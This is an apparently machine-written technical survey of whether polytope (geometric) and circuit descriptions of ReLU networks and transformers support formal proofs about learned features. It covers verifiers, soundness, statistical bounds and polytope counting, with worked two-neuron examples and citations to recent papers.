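# Whether geometric and circuit descriptions of neural networks support formal reasoning about learned features

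## Features, circuits and what makes a claim about them formal

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs, in terms of the quantities it computes along the way. Formal verification, an older branch of computer science, aims to prove that a program has a stated property on every input it may receive. Several research groups are now trying to combine the two to prove statements about what a network has learned. They start from either a geometric description or a circuit description. A geometric description divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region the network reduces to a simple formula. A circuit description picks out a small part of the network and attributes some behaviour to it. Whether either description supports a proof depends on what "feature", "circuit" and "proof" mean, and people use at least the first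 two loosely.

### Layers, activations and ReLU

The simplest kind of neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result. The most important such function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry of the output ReLU(Wx + b) is one neuron's activation for that input. A layer with 500 neurons therefore maps every input to a point in a 500-dimensional activation space. Training sets W and b, and once it ends, the network is a precisely defined mathematical function.

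Layers that only multiply by constants and add constants compute an affine map (a linear map plus a constant), however many are stacked. ReLU makes the network nonlinear by switching each neuron on or off depending on the input. The inputs that share the same on/off pattern form a convex region, called a polytope, on which the whole network is a single affine map.

Language models are mostly transformers, which alternate between two kinds of block. MLP blocks are like the layers above, and attention blocks carry information from one word position to another. Every block adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that the original transformer used ReLU in its MLP blocks. Many later models use smoother functions, and attention is not piecewise affine either, so the exact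 polytope picture does not simply carry over to them.

### Features, directions and superposition

What a network has learned should show up in its activations, and a piece of it is usually called a *feature*. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal influence on it, so that strengthening or suppressing the structure changes the network's behaviour to match. They define a concept as a distinct and reusable unit of information, such as "a dog" or "the colour red", which need not have a human name. The geometric part of this definition is mathematical but the concept is not, and much of the difficulty in proving things about features comes from the concept.

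The most popular hypothesis about the geometry of features is that each one is a *direction*, a fixed vector φ in activation space. The dot product of φ with the activation vector h then measures how strongly the feature is present, and h is roughly a weighted sum of such vectors, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, with weights that depend on the input. If this holds, researchers can use simple tools to find φ, measure it, and add more of it to see what happens. Barez and colleagues treat the view as only a useful approximation, because researchers have also found features that spread over several interacting subspaces and representations that rely on nonlinear transformations.

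Researchers study directions, even though single neurons would be much easier, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. It also shows one in the language model GPT-2 Medium that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is *superposition*: the network represents more features than it has neurons, so the feature directions cannot all be at right angles, and features have to share neurons.

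For example, two activation values can represent three features whose directions are (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which point 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. If the next layer applies ReLU, these become 1, 0 and 0, which removes the interference and recovers the feature without loss. Black and colleagues, following earlier work by Elhage and colleagues, describe real networks as handling small interference terms this way. If two features are present at once, each at strength 1, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so each of the two comes out at half its true strength. Superposition therefore causes little error only when features seldom occur together.

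This remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite Lecomte and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Researchers who accept the hypothesis often look for the directions with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that reconstructs activations using a few units from a large dictionary.

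### Circuits and patching

A neural network can be represented as a graph whose nodes are components, such as neurons or attention heads, and whose edges show how values flow between them. A *circuit* is a subgraph claimed to produce a particular behaviour. It can't run by itself because its nodes need values from the rest of the network. In *patching*, the experimenter overwrites the activations outside the circuit with chosen values and lets the circuit compute the rest. These values may be zeros, averages over a dataset, or activations from other inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, recount the standard objection that zeros are arbitrary and may never have occurred in training.

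A circuit counts as *faithful* if its outputs stay close to those of the full network. The term means little without a stated measure of closeness, set of inputs and choice of patching values. A circuit that passed may fail if any of these changes. The same caution applies to every other simplified description of a network.

### What a formal claim needs

People mostly establish faithfulness by experiment, running the circuit and the network on a collection of inputs and reporting how well the two agree. A formal claim needs a network with fixed weights, a set of inputs or a probability distribution over them, a property stated in mathematical notation, and a proof. In practice the proof is largely a computation, together with an argument that the computation may fail to confirm a true property but never confirms a false one.

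Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits labels an image x as 7. A typical statement about it would be that for every image whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε, the output for 7 exceeds the output for every other digit. The condition on the inputs and the condition on the outputs together make up a *specification*. A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that a given network meets a specification, or to find a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on a yearly contest among verifiers, uses "instance" for a specification together with a network and a time limit. The query is usually whether some input meets the input condition but violates the output condition. In the terms of *FAME* (2026), a paper on provable explanations, a query is SAT if such a counterexample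 exists and UNSAT if none does, so UNSAT means that the network meets the specification.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) allows a verifier to answer true, false or unknown. The verifier is *sound* if it answers true only for true statements, and *complete* if it answers true for every true statement. A verifier with both properties settles every query, given enough time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists PyRAT as one that does so for ReLU networks.

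Soundness and completeness are each easy to get alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. As Szász and colleagues observe, a program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete, because it can never find a counterexample to a true statement. But such a program only tests samples, so it may accept any number of false statements. Many sound verifiers are incomplete because they compute with ranges wider than the real ones, which can lead them to answer "unknown" about a true statement. The contest's organisers treat a wrong answer as the worse failure. A correct answer earns ten points, an unknown earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

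Theorems about a network with fixed weights describe a function on real numbers, but computers round. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the precision or order of floating-point operations, and these misled every verifier they tested. Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. Earlier editions of the contest accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance, so in principle a proof and a counterexample for the same statement could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rule in 2026, but concede that cases very close to a boundary still depend on the details of the machine arithmetic.

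### Three strengths of claim

The strongest formal claims hold for every input in a region. Hadad and colleagues prove such claims about circuits: for every input within a set distance of certain images, and with everything outside the circuit set to zero, the circuit's output differs from the full network's by at most a tolerance δ. The region is continuous, so testing individual inputs cannot cover it. They also examined circuits produced by the ordinary sampling method. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, all of these circuits had passed on the samples, but only 19.2 per cent stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

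A proved lower bound on average performance is weaker, but it can cover every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their theorems have the form "accuracy over all inputs is at least b". There are only 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so they could also compute the exact accuracy by brute force, and it averages 0.9992 across the models. A much shorter proof, which uses some knowledge of how the models work, gives an average b of 0.9531. This bound is certain rather than probabilistic, but it doesn't identify which inputs a model gets wrong, and an accuracy of 0.9531 allows about 787,000 errors. A true bound is called *vacuous* if it adds nothing to what was already known, such as the bound that accuracy is at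 least zero.

Nobody can enumerate the possible inputs for ordinary text or write down their distribution, but one can draw samples from it. A statistical bound then gives a formal guarantee that holds with a stated probability. The basic tool is Hoeffding's inequality. If a loss always lies in an interval of width Δ, then with probability at least 1 − p its true average exceeds its average over N independent samples by at most Δ√(ln(1/p)/(2N)).

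Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, apply this to the language model Llama-3-8B. They measure loss in bits per token, smoothed so that it stays bounded. Lower is better, and blind guessing over the whole vocabulary gives a loss of 16.969. With 10,000 samples and p = 0.05, the margin is about 0.21 bits, which puts the model's true average loss below 5.499. They then bound the same loss indirectly, through a version of the model in which a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations at layer 30. Because the reconstruction is imperfect, the bound rises to 7.919 bits, which is still far below the loss from blind guessing.

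The 95 per cent refers to the random draw of samples, not to the share of inputs on which the model does well. The bound no longer holds if later inputs come from a different distribution, for instance if someone picks them to cause trouble. But if the samples were drawn independently and the model did not change in response to them, results on 10,000 inputs support a conclusion about the rest of the distribution, which an ordinary test report does not. Verification tools have begun to include claims of this kind. Kaulen and colleagues describe one with a mode that scales to larger networks but offers only probabilistic guarantees.

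### What the network computes, whether a description matches it, and what it means

Theorems of equal strength can be about different things. The statement about the digit image is about what the network computes, and so would be a proof that some neuron is active throughout a region. The circuit theorem of Hadad and colleagues is about whether a simplified description matches the network. Neither kind of theorem is a claim about meaning, such as that a certain direction represents dog noses.

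These are easy to confuse. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers often interpret a language model by examining a stand-in network, such as a sparse autoencoder, rather than the model itself. Another language model usually then labels each unit by summarising the inputs on which it is active. Ladner and Althoff imagine a stand-in whose active units are always the same harmless ones, whatever the input. Its readings would provably stay the same when someone rephrased a sentence, but they would have nothing to do with the model. A stand-in could also match the model exactly and still have a mislabelled unit, because a proof of the match would not cover the labels. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal accordingly apply their notion of faithfulness only to the model's predictions, not to the meaning of individual features.

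A meaning can enter a specification if it can be defined exactly. "The largest of four numbers" has an exact definition, so Gross and colleagues could prove how often their models get it right. Because "a handwritten seven" has no such definition, the proof about the image x establishes only that nearby images get the same label as x. A person supplied the judgment that x shows a seven. For a feature such as "pathogen", the prover would have to specify a substitute, perhaps a list of sample texts, and then argue by other means that the substitute is close enough.

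## How a ReLU network divides its input space into polytopes

Statements about what a network computes are the easiest to prove. For a ReLU network, these proofs can start from an exact description of the network as a set of polytopes with one affine map in each. The network's weights and biases determine both the maps and the boundaries of the polytopes.

### The affine map for one activation pattern

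Write Wₖ and bₖ for the weights and constants of layer k. Let Dₖ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of layer k that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Multiplying by Dₖ does the same as applying ReLU, provided the pattern is the right one for the input. The values that enter the ReLUs of layer k are then Aₖx + cₖ, with A₁ = W₁, c₁ = b₁ and

Aₖ = WₖDₖ₋₁Aₖ₋₁,  cₖ = WₖDₖ₋₁cₖ₋₁ + bₖ.

Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, prove this by induction on the layers. For a network with two hidden layers it multiplies out to

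f(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

The same quantities determine which inputs have the pattern. A neuron is on when its value before the ReLU is positive, and off when that value is zero or less. The value is one entry of Aₖx + cₖ, which is affine in x, so each neuron contributes one linear inequality. The inputs that satisfy an inequality form a half-space, which lies on one side of a flat boundary. Intersections of half-spaces are convex, so the inputs that share a pattern form a convex polytope with at most as many walls as the network has hidden neurons. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, proved the convexity for any activation function made of straight pieces.

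The argument is not circular, even though the inequalities for layer 2 are correct only for inputs that have the stated pattern in layer 1. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) explains why. The first layer's inequalities don't depend on any other layer's pattern, so an input that satisfies them has the stated pattern in that layer. The second layer's inequalities are therefore correct for that input, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

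Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024), in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, treat such a network as an affine spline, a continuous function assembled from affine pieces, and write it as

f(x) = Σ (A_ω x + c_ω) · 1[x ∈ ω],

where the sum runs over all polytopes ω and the last factor is 1 inside ω and 0 elsewhere. Because the function is continuous, neighbouring maps have to agree along their shared wall. That ties the pieces tightly together, and a network can represent far fewer functions than someone could assemble from unrelated pieces.

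### A network with two neurons

Take two inputs x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and let

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2),  h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1),  y = 2h1 − h2.

The neurons switch on or off along the lines x1 = x2 and x1 + x2 = 1, which are the two diagonals of the unit square. These lines cut the square into four triangles, one for each activation pattern.

| Neurons on | Polytope within the square | y | Largest y |
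|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | right-hand triangle: x1 > x2, x1 + x2 > 1 | x1 − 3x2 + 1 | 2, at (1, 0) |
| h1 only | bottom triangle: x1 > x2, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 2x1 − 2x2 | 2, at (1, 0) |
| h2 only | top triangle: x1 ≤ x2, x1 + x2 > 1 | 1 − x1 − x2 | 0, approached at x1 + x2 = 1 |
| neither | left-hand triangle: x1 ≤ x2, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 |

We can prove that y ≤ 2 on the whole square by maximising y over each triangle. Maximising a linear function under linear inequalities is a *linear program*, which computers solve quickly. In the bottom triangle, adding twice x1 ≤ 1 to twice −x2 ≤ 0 gives 2x1 − 2x2 ≤ 2, so y ≤ 2. In the right-hand triangle, adding x1 ≤ 1 to three times −x2 ≤ 0 gives x1 − 3x2 ≤ 1, so y ≤ 2 again. In the top triangle, x1 + x2 is at least 1, so y ≤ 0, and in the left-hand triangle y is 0. The triangles cover the square, so y ≤ 2 everywhere on it. No smaller bound holds, since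 y equals 2 at (1, 0).

Every linear program with a finite maximum has multipliers like these 2s and 3s. Solvers work with rounded numbers, but anyone who converts a solver's multipliers to exact fractions can check the result by addition, without trusting the solver.

This bound has a shorter proof. On the square, h1 is at most 1 and h2 is at least 0, so y is at most 2. Many sound but incomplete verifiers bound neurons one at a time in roughly this way, and it often suffices. For the sum h1 + h2, however, the result is too loose. Each neuron can reach 1, so the short argument gives a bound of 2, but the four linear programs give 1 because the two neurons never reach 1 together.

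The maps in the table also change by the same amount wherever the input crosses x1 + x2 = 1 in the same direction. From the bottom triangle to the right-hand one, the coefficients of x1 and x2 go from (2, −2) to (1, −3). From the left-hand triangle to the top one, they go from (0, 0) to (−1, −1). Both changes are (−1, −1), which is what h2 adds when it switches on. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (Finkel, Fu and Wu, 2026) studies these jumps in networks without the constants b. With one hidden layer, each neuron's jump is a matrix of rank at most one and is the same wherever that neuron switches. The paper also proves, for any depth, that for almost all choices of weights, any small enough change to the weights leaves the set of patterns that occur unchanged, so the walls move a little but no polytope appears or vanishes.

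### Why the boundaries of later layers bend

A neuron added in a second layer, g = ReLU(2h1 − h2 − ½), is on where y exceeds ½. In the bottom triangle, its boundary is the line x1 − x2 = ¼, which has slope 1. In the right-hand triangle, the formula for y is different, so the boundary becomes x1 − 3x2 = −½, which has slope 1/3. The two pieces meet at (5/8, 3/8), on the line where h2 switches. In the other two triangles y never exceeds 0, so the boundary doesn't enter them.

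So g has a single boundary with one bend. The boundary is straight inside each first-layer polytope, because g receives one affine function of the input there, so the smaller polytopes it creates are still convex. The boundary splits two of the four triangles, which makes six polytopes in all.

Balestriero and colleagues explain that, in general, a boundary from a later layer folds each time it crosses a boundary from an earlier one. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, note that such a bent boundary, unlike a flat one, can cross itself or consist of separate pieces. Balestriero and colleagues show this folding in a five-layer image classifier trained to tell Egyptian cats from tabbies, using SplineCam, a tool that computes the polytopes exactly on a flat two-dimensional slice of the input space. A slice through three training photographs contains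 a huge number of polytopes. The line that separates the two breeds is a single flat boundary from the last layer that the four earlier layers have folded many times.

### Exact explanations from one polytope

Inside one polytope, a ReLU classifier is linear, so it is fairly easy to interpret: each input coordinate has a weight for each class. In 2018, Chu and colleagues used this property in a method called OpenBox. It computes the activation pattern of every training example and stores each new polytope with its linear classifier. The classifier's weights serve as the explanation for every input in that polytope.

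Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. The networks had ten hidden neurons and distinguished either ankle boots from bags or coats from pullovers. On 600 test images for each task, the stored linear classifiers necessarily matched the network's predictions exactly. LIME's predictions differed somewhat from the network's for boots and bags and greatly for coats and pullovers, and some of its probabilities fell outside the range from 0 to 1. They also compared each image's explanation with that of its nearest neighbour. OpenBox's explanations were identical about half the time, which happens whenever both images lie in the same polytope.

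These explanations are exact only in their arithmetic. The researchers looked at pictures of the weights and judged that they highlight the ankle and heel of a boot. The networks were also close to linear. In one of them, trained with constraints that keep its weights sparse and non-negative, a single polytope held more than 98 per cent of the coat and pullover images, and its linear classifier labelled 89.4 per cent of those correctly. If a network scattered its data over millions of polytopes, almost every image would have a separate explanation, which would be equally exact but much less useful.

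*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) uses polytopes to answer "why" and "why not" questions about the decisions of a controller, such as one that steers a vehicle. For a "why" question, the algorithm runs the input through the network, records the activation pattern and writes down the inequalities that define its polytope. It then adds an inequality for each rival output, requiring the chosen output to be larger. Together, the inequalities describe the part of the polytope where the network makes this choice.

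Many of the inequalities are usually redundant. To test one, the algorithm leaves it out and solves a linear program to find how far a point can move in the direction that inequality restricts while still satisfying the others. If the point can't move past the omitted inequality's boundary, that inequality is redundant and the algorithm discards it. The explanation consists of the inequalities that remain.

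Suppose the two-neuron network gets the input (0.9, 0.3), and someone asks why y is above ½. Both neurons are on, so there are four inequalities for the square, two for the activation pattern and one for the decision. Only three are needed to define the region: x1 ≤ 1, x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and x1 − 3x2 ≥ −½. These three imply the condition that switches on h1, so the minimal list omits it, even though h1 supplies everything positive in y. A minimal list of inequalities describes the shape of a region well, but it can leave out a step that matters to how the network computed its output.

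For a "why not" question, the algorithm first uses a linear program to check whether any input in the same polytope produces the other output. If one does, the explanation is the one inequality that separates the two outputs. Otherwise the algorithm flips each neuron of the pattern in turn, then each pair, and so on, until it finds a polytope where some input produces the other output. It then reports the inequalities on which the two patterns differ. For instance, we can ask why y is not above ½ at (0.2, 0.6), where both neurons are off and y is 0 throughout the polytope. Flipping h2 leads to the top triangle, where y is never positive. Flipping h1 leads to the bottom triangle, where y can exceed ½, so the explanation is that x1 ≤ x2.

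Woods and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how well this works on a real controller. A "why" answer takes little computation, about one linear program per neuron. A "why not" answer may require checking every pattern, though they expect the search to stop early in practice. They concede that the explanations are arguably not very satisfying, since every inequality can involve every input and the list tends to grow with the network. They suggest giving the corners of the polytope instead, which works for a controller with a few inputs but becomes impractical with many, since even a cube in D dimensions has 2ᴰ corners.

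The marching step also contains a fairly harmless mistake. Woods and colleagues assume that flipping any one neuron gives a neighbouring polytope. Gaines and Bi show that this holds only if the neuron's inequality forms a wall of the polytope. If the inequality is redundant, the flipped pattern does not give a neighbour and may not exist. Flipping g on in the left-hand triangle, for example, gives a pattern that no input produces. The algorithm tests every polytope for feasibility before using it, so it solves some linear programs unnecessarily but doesn't return an impossible answer. A bigger worry is that the number of flipped neurons is not a distance between inputs, so the polytope the algorithm finds first may be further away than one it has yet to try.

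### How many polytopes there are

A network with n hidden neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns. Real networks have far fewer, partly because a few input dimensions don't leave room for more. With one hidden layer and d inputs, the boundaries are n flat hyperplanes, and these cut the space into at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

polytopes, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. For 16 neurons and four inputs the sum is 2,517, against 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns on paper. Gaines and Bi trained five networks of this size, and every one had exactly 2,517 polytopes.

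In deeper networks, later neurons also depend on earlier ones. In the small example, g can be on only if h1 is on, so only six of the eight patterns occur. Chu and colleagues found 266 patterns in a network with 22 hidden neurons, out of about 4.2 million conceivable ones. They collected only the patterns produced by their 20,000 training points, so the network may well have more.

The number of linear regions also depends on how the term is defined. Stargalla and colleagues found six different definitions in use, and some earlier papers contain small errors from mixing them up. In one of their examples, a network with two inputs and six neurons has seven activation patterns, but only five of them cover any area, and the function it computes has just three affine pieces. A network can compute the same affine map on neighbouring polytopes, so the number of polytopes depends on how the weights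 produce the function as well as on the function itself.

Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting a ReLU network's polytopes exactly is #P-hard, even with one hidden layer. This puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions, so nobody expects a fast method that works in general. With two hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether the network's function has more than one affine piece.

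The usual way to list polytopes is to start in one, use linear programs to find its walls, cross each wall and repeat. Wei and colleagues prove that this finds every polytope inside a bounded box. Any two cells that a layer cuts out of a convex region can be joined by a straight line, and after a small nudge that line crosses one boundary at a time, so a chain of neighbours always connects them. They apply this argument layer by layer. Their worst-case count of linear programs for splitting one polytope grows like m(m + 1)ᵈ, where m is the number of boundaries that cross it and d is the input dimension. The main difficulty is that this count grows exponentially with d.

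Random sampling takes much less computation. Balestriero (2024), in *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions*, found that it works well for large polytopes, but that the computation needed to find small ones grows exponentially with the input dimension. The computation for his own exact algorithm grows only linearly with the dimension and with the number of polytopes. Small polytopes matter as much as large ones for a proof, since a counterexample may lie in any of them.

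The number of polytopes is still the obstacle. Gaines and Bi found about five million in networks with five inputs and four hidden layers of 16 neurons, and their largest networks took up to twelve hours on 32 processors. They also tried a network that predicts Californian house prices from eight numbers, with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. They stopped the search at eight million polytopes, out of about 1.5 trillion by the formula above. This network is tiny by modern standards, and proofs about larger ones have to cover only a small region of inputs or treat many polytopes at once.

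### How the polytopes connect

Gaines and Bi represent the enormous number of polytopes as a graph, connecting two polytopes if they share a wall. They prove that a polytope has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of inputs, however wide or deep the network is. This bound holds for fully connected ReLU networks with almost any weights, excluding special cases such as exactly parallel boundaries.

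Each wall separates two polytopes, so the average number of neighbours is twice the number of walls divided by the number of polytopes. Removing one neuron of the last layer merges the polytopes that its boundary had split, and the boundary is an arrangement of the same kind with one dimension fewer, so the proof can use induction on the number of neurons and the dimension together. For the two-neuron network, taken over the whole plane, the average is 2. Adding g raises it to 2⅓, still below the bound of 4. In the trained networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 neurons, the average was 9.80, just under the bound of 10.

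Their other result limits how many walls one has to cross to get from any polytope to any other. In a network with ℓ hidden layers of at most m neurons each, (m + 1)^ℓ crossings are always enough, regardless of the number of inputs. For those same networks the bound is 17⁴ = 83,521, but the two polytopes furthest apart were separated by only about 71 crossings.

This bound helps with marching when the network has few inputs. A polytope of the house-price network has at most 16 neighbours on average, so most of its 128 possible flips don't lead to a neighbour, and finding the actual walls first saves work. For an image of 784 pixels the bound is 1,568, which is more than the number of neurons in many small networks, so the bound doesn't help there. Polytopes that contain data also tended to have more than 2d neighbours in all three of the real datasets that Gaines and Bi tried, which they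 can't yet fully explain. The geometry alone doesn't show whether a polytope means anything.

### Where exactness stops

Everything so far assumes that the network's components are piecewise linear. Convolutions are, and so is batch normalisation after training, when it only rescales by fixed numbers. A softmax at the output, which turns scores into probabilities, can be ignored if we only need to know which score is largest. But several standard parts of a transformer are not piecewise linear.

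GELU, a common replacement for ReLU, is the function zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Its slope changes continuously, so it is not affine on any interval. Balestriero and colleagues mention that their results extend to many smooth activation functions under a probabilistic view. For GELU, Φ(z) is treated as the probability that the neuron is on, and the diagonal entries of D become numbers between 0 and 1 instead of zeros and ones.

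With these soft entries, the formula for f(x) still gives the exact output for any input. But D now changes with every small change in the input, so neighbouring inputs no longer share a map, and no finite list of inequalities defines the region where a map is valid. The frozen map also gives the wrong sensitivity to small changes. At z = 1 the soft entry is about 0.84, while the true slope of GELU is about 1.08. For ReLU, the entry and the slope always agree inside a polytope.

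Proofs about smooth networks are still possible, but they rely on bounds. GELU is never above ReLU and never more than about 0.17 below it. If the two-neuron network used GELU, these bounds would show that y is at most 2 + 0.17 = 2.17 on the square. The actual maximum is about 1.68, so the bound is loose. In a deep network, such gaps can grow as they pass through each layer's weights, until the bound is too loose to be useful. Approximating GELU with more straight pieces makes the gaps smaller but creates more regions to check.

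Attention causes a different problem. An attention block uses a softmax of scores to give each word position a weight, then outputs a weighted average of vectors from those positions. The block would be linear if the weights were fixed, but they depend on the same input as the vectors, so the block multiplies functions of the input together. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of an activation vector and divides by the vector's standard deviation, which also changes with the input.

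If the MLP blocks use ReLU, freezing the attention weights and the divisors at their values for one text gives a model that again has exact polytopes. However, this frozen model is certain to agree with the real model only on that text. Any claim about other texts needs a bound on the difference between the two models, which makes it a claim about how well a simplified description matches the network.

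Balestriero and colleagues make the more modest point that transformers contain networks of the kind they study. For a single MLP block with ReLU, everything above is exact. But its inputs are activation vectors, and most vectors in one of its polytopes may never arise from any text. An attempt to prove something about the whole polytope can therefore fail because of a vector the model would never produce.

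## Whether polytopes correspond to features

In 2022, Black and colleagues proposed that polytopes are the right units for describing what a network has learned. They describe a feature as a group of nearby polytopes with similar affine maps. These polytopes lie in the activation space of a hidden layer. We can identify which polytope contains a given activation vector by recording which neurons in that layer and later layers are on.

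The polytope proposal modifies the direction view of features more than it replaces it. The rest of the network is affine inside one polytope, so adding a fixed vector has the same effect everywhere in that polytope. Vectors in nearby polytopes also tend to point in similar directions.

The definition is too loose to use in a proof because it sets no limit on how far apart the polytopes in a group may be or how much their maps may differ. Limiting the difference between neighbours wouldn't be enough, because many small differences along a chain of polytopes can add up to a large one. A specification would need a fixed list of polytopes, or a rule for deciding whether an activation vector belongs to the group.

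### The case against directions alone

If a feature is a direction, the length of the activation vector should affect only how strongly the feature is present. Black and colleagues tested this by multiplying a hidden layer's activations in InceptionV1 by a constant, which leaves their direction unchanged. For a picture of a cougar, this changed the network's answer to cheetah. Scaling wouldn't change the ranking of classes in a purely linear network, because every class score would scale equally. In a ReLU network, it switches some later neurons on or off, which changes the direction of the later activations. Black and colleagues conclude that directions keep their meaning only within some range of lengths, and that the direction view doesn't specify that range.

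ReLU is only part of the reason that scaling an activation vector h can change the ranking of classes. Inside a single polytope, the class scores are Mh + c, and scaling h by s changes them to sMh + c. Because c doesn't scale, the ranking can change without any neuron switching on or off. For example, if two classes have scores 2s and s + 3, the second score is higher when s is below 3, and the first is higher when s is above 3.

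Black and colleagues also argue that a complete list of feature directions would not be enough to predict a network's behaviour. Each combination of active features produces its own interference, which pushes a different set of neurons past their thresholds. Unless features rarely occur together, predicting which neurons will be on for a given combination requires calculating the interference for that particular combination.

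In an online discussion of the paper, one reader answered that the direction view does not require a linear network. Directions can be meaningful after each nonlinear step, and the nonlinearities turn the meaningful directions of one layer into those of the next. The reader also noted that transformers rescale the activation vector every time a block reads from the residual stream. This would make it hard to preserve a meaning that depended on the vector's length, so training should favour directions. Lee Sharkey, one of the paper's two lead authors, agreed that this seemed reasonable. He added that the two views can coincide when every polytope boundary passes through the origin, because each polytope is then a cone and scaling a vector never takes it out of its cone.

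### How much one boundary changes the map

The proposal depends on the premise that neighbouring polytopes have similar maps. Black and colleagues argue that the activation patterns on either side of the boundary between them differ in only one neuron, so the computation is otherwise the same. We can calculate exactly how much that neuron changes the map.

Suppose that only one neuron switches at the wall. Let rx + b be its value before the ReLU, where r is a row vector, and let the column vector m be the effect of one unit of its output on the network's output. The earlier layers determine r and the later layers determine m. All the other neurons have the same state on both sides, so r and m are the same on both sides too. When the neuron is on, it contributes m(rx + b) to the output, and when it is off, it contributes nothing. The two linear maps therefore differ by

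A_on − A_off = mr.

A column m times a row r is a matrix mr of rank one. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to recover a network's weights from its outputs. Black and colleagues suggest measuring the difference between two maps by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The Frobenius norm of mr is ‖m‖ · ‖r‖, the length of m times the length of r.

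With one hidden layer, r and m are the weights into and out of the neuron. In a deeper network, their entries are sums of products of weights along the active paths into and out of it. In both cases, the change has no upper limit unless the weights are bounded. In the two-neuron network described earlier, changing the output weight of h2 from −1 to −100 moves no boundary, but the map's change across h2's boundary grows from (−1, −1) to (−100, −100).

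A limit on the weights has to apply to the product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Limiting only the incoming weights would not help because, as Abad and colleagues explain, we can multiply them and the neuron's constant by any positive number and divide the outgoing weights by the same number without changing the function the network computes.

Black and colleagues assume that no neuron has unusually large weights, and they claim only that neighbouring polytopes are similar "in expectation". In the discussion, Sharkey conceded that the difference between neighbours can be arbitrarily large if the weights are unbounded. The assumption doesn't follow from the geometry, so it has to be checked for each network.

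Similar outputs also do not imply similar maps. The switching neuron's contribution m(rx + b) is zero at the wall and has length ‖m‖ · ‖r‖ · d at distance d from it, so outputs close to the wall are always similar on the two sides, however different the maps are.

Over a path that crosses several walls, the total change in the map is at most the sum of the individual products. This bound is provable but may be loose, because the changes can partly cancel. Black and colleagues use a simpler measure, the number of neurons on which two patterns differ, which ignores the sizes of the changes.

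The one-neuron rule has exceptions. A lemma in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022), a paper on analysing learned controllers, shows that a neuron can switch at a wall only if its boundary coincides with the wall there. Two neurons with the same boundary therefore switch together, and the change in the linear map can have rank two. Crossing a wall may also leave the linear map unchanged, for instance when a whole layer is off, as Rolnick and Kording point out in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019). Such crossings are unusual, however. Hanin and Rolnick prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) that for almost all weights, most regions have different linear maps. Grouping polytopes by their linear maps therefore nearly always requires a tolerance for differences between the maps.

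Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, tested whether the number of linear regions indicates how much a network's function bends. They trained VGG8 and ResNet18 image classifiers and followed 1,024 closed paths through the input space, each joining shifted copies of one training image. On each path they counted the regions and measured how far the output departed from a straight line between successive copies. Rank correlations between the two measures were weak, ranging from −0.15 to 0.27. When they gave a fifth of the training images wrong labels, VGG8's output bent more on nearly every path, but the number of regions rose on almost none.

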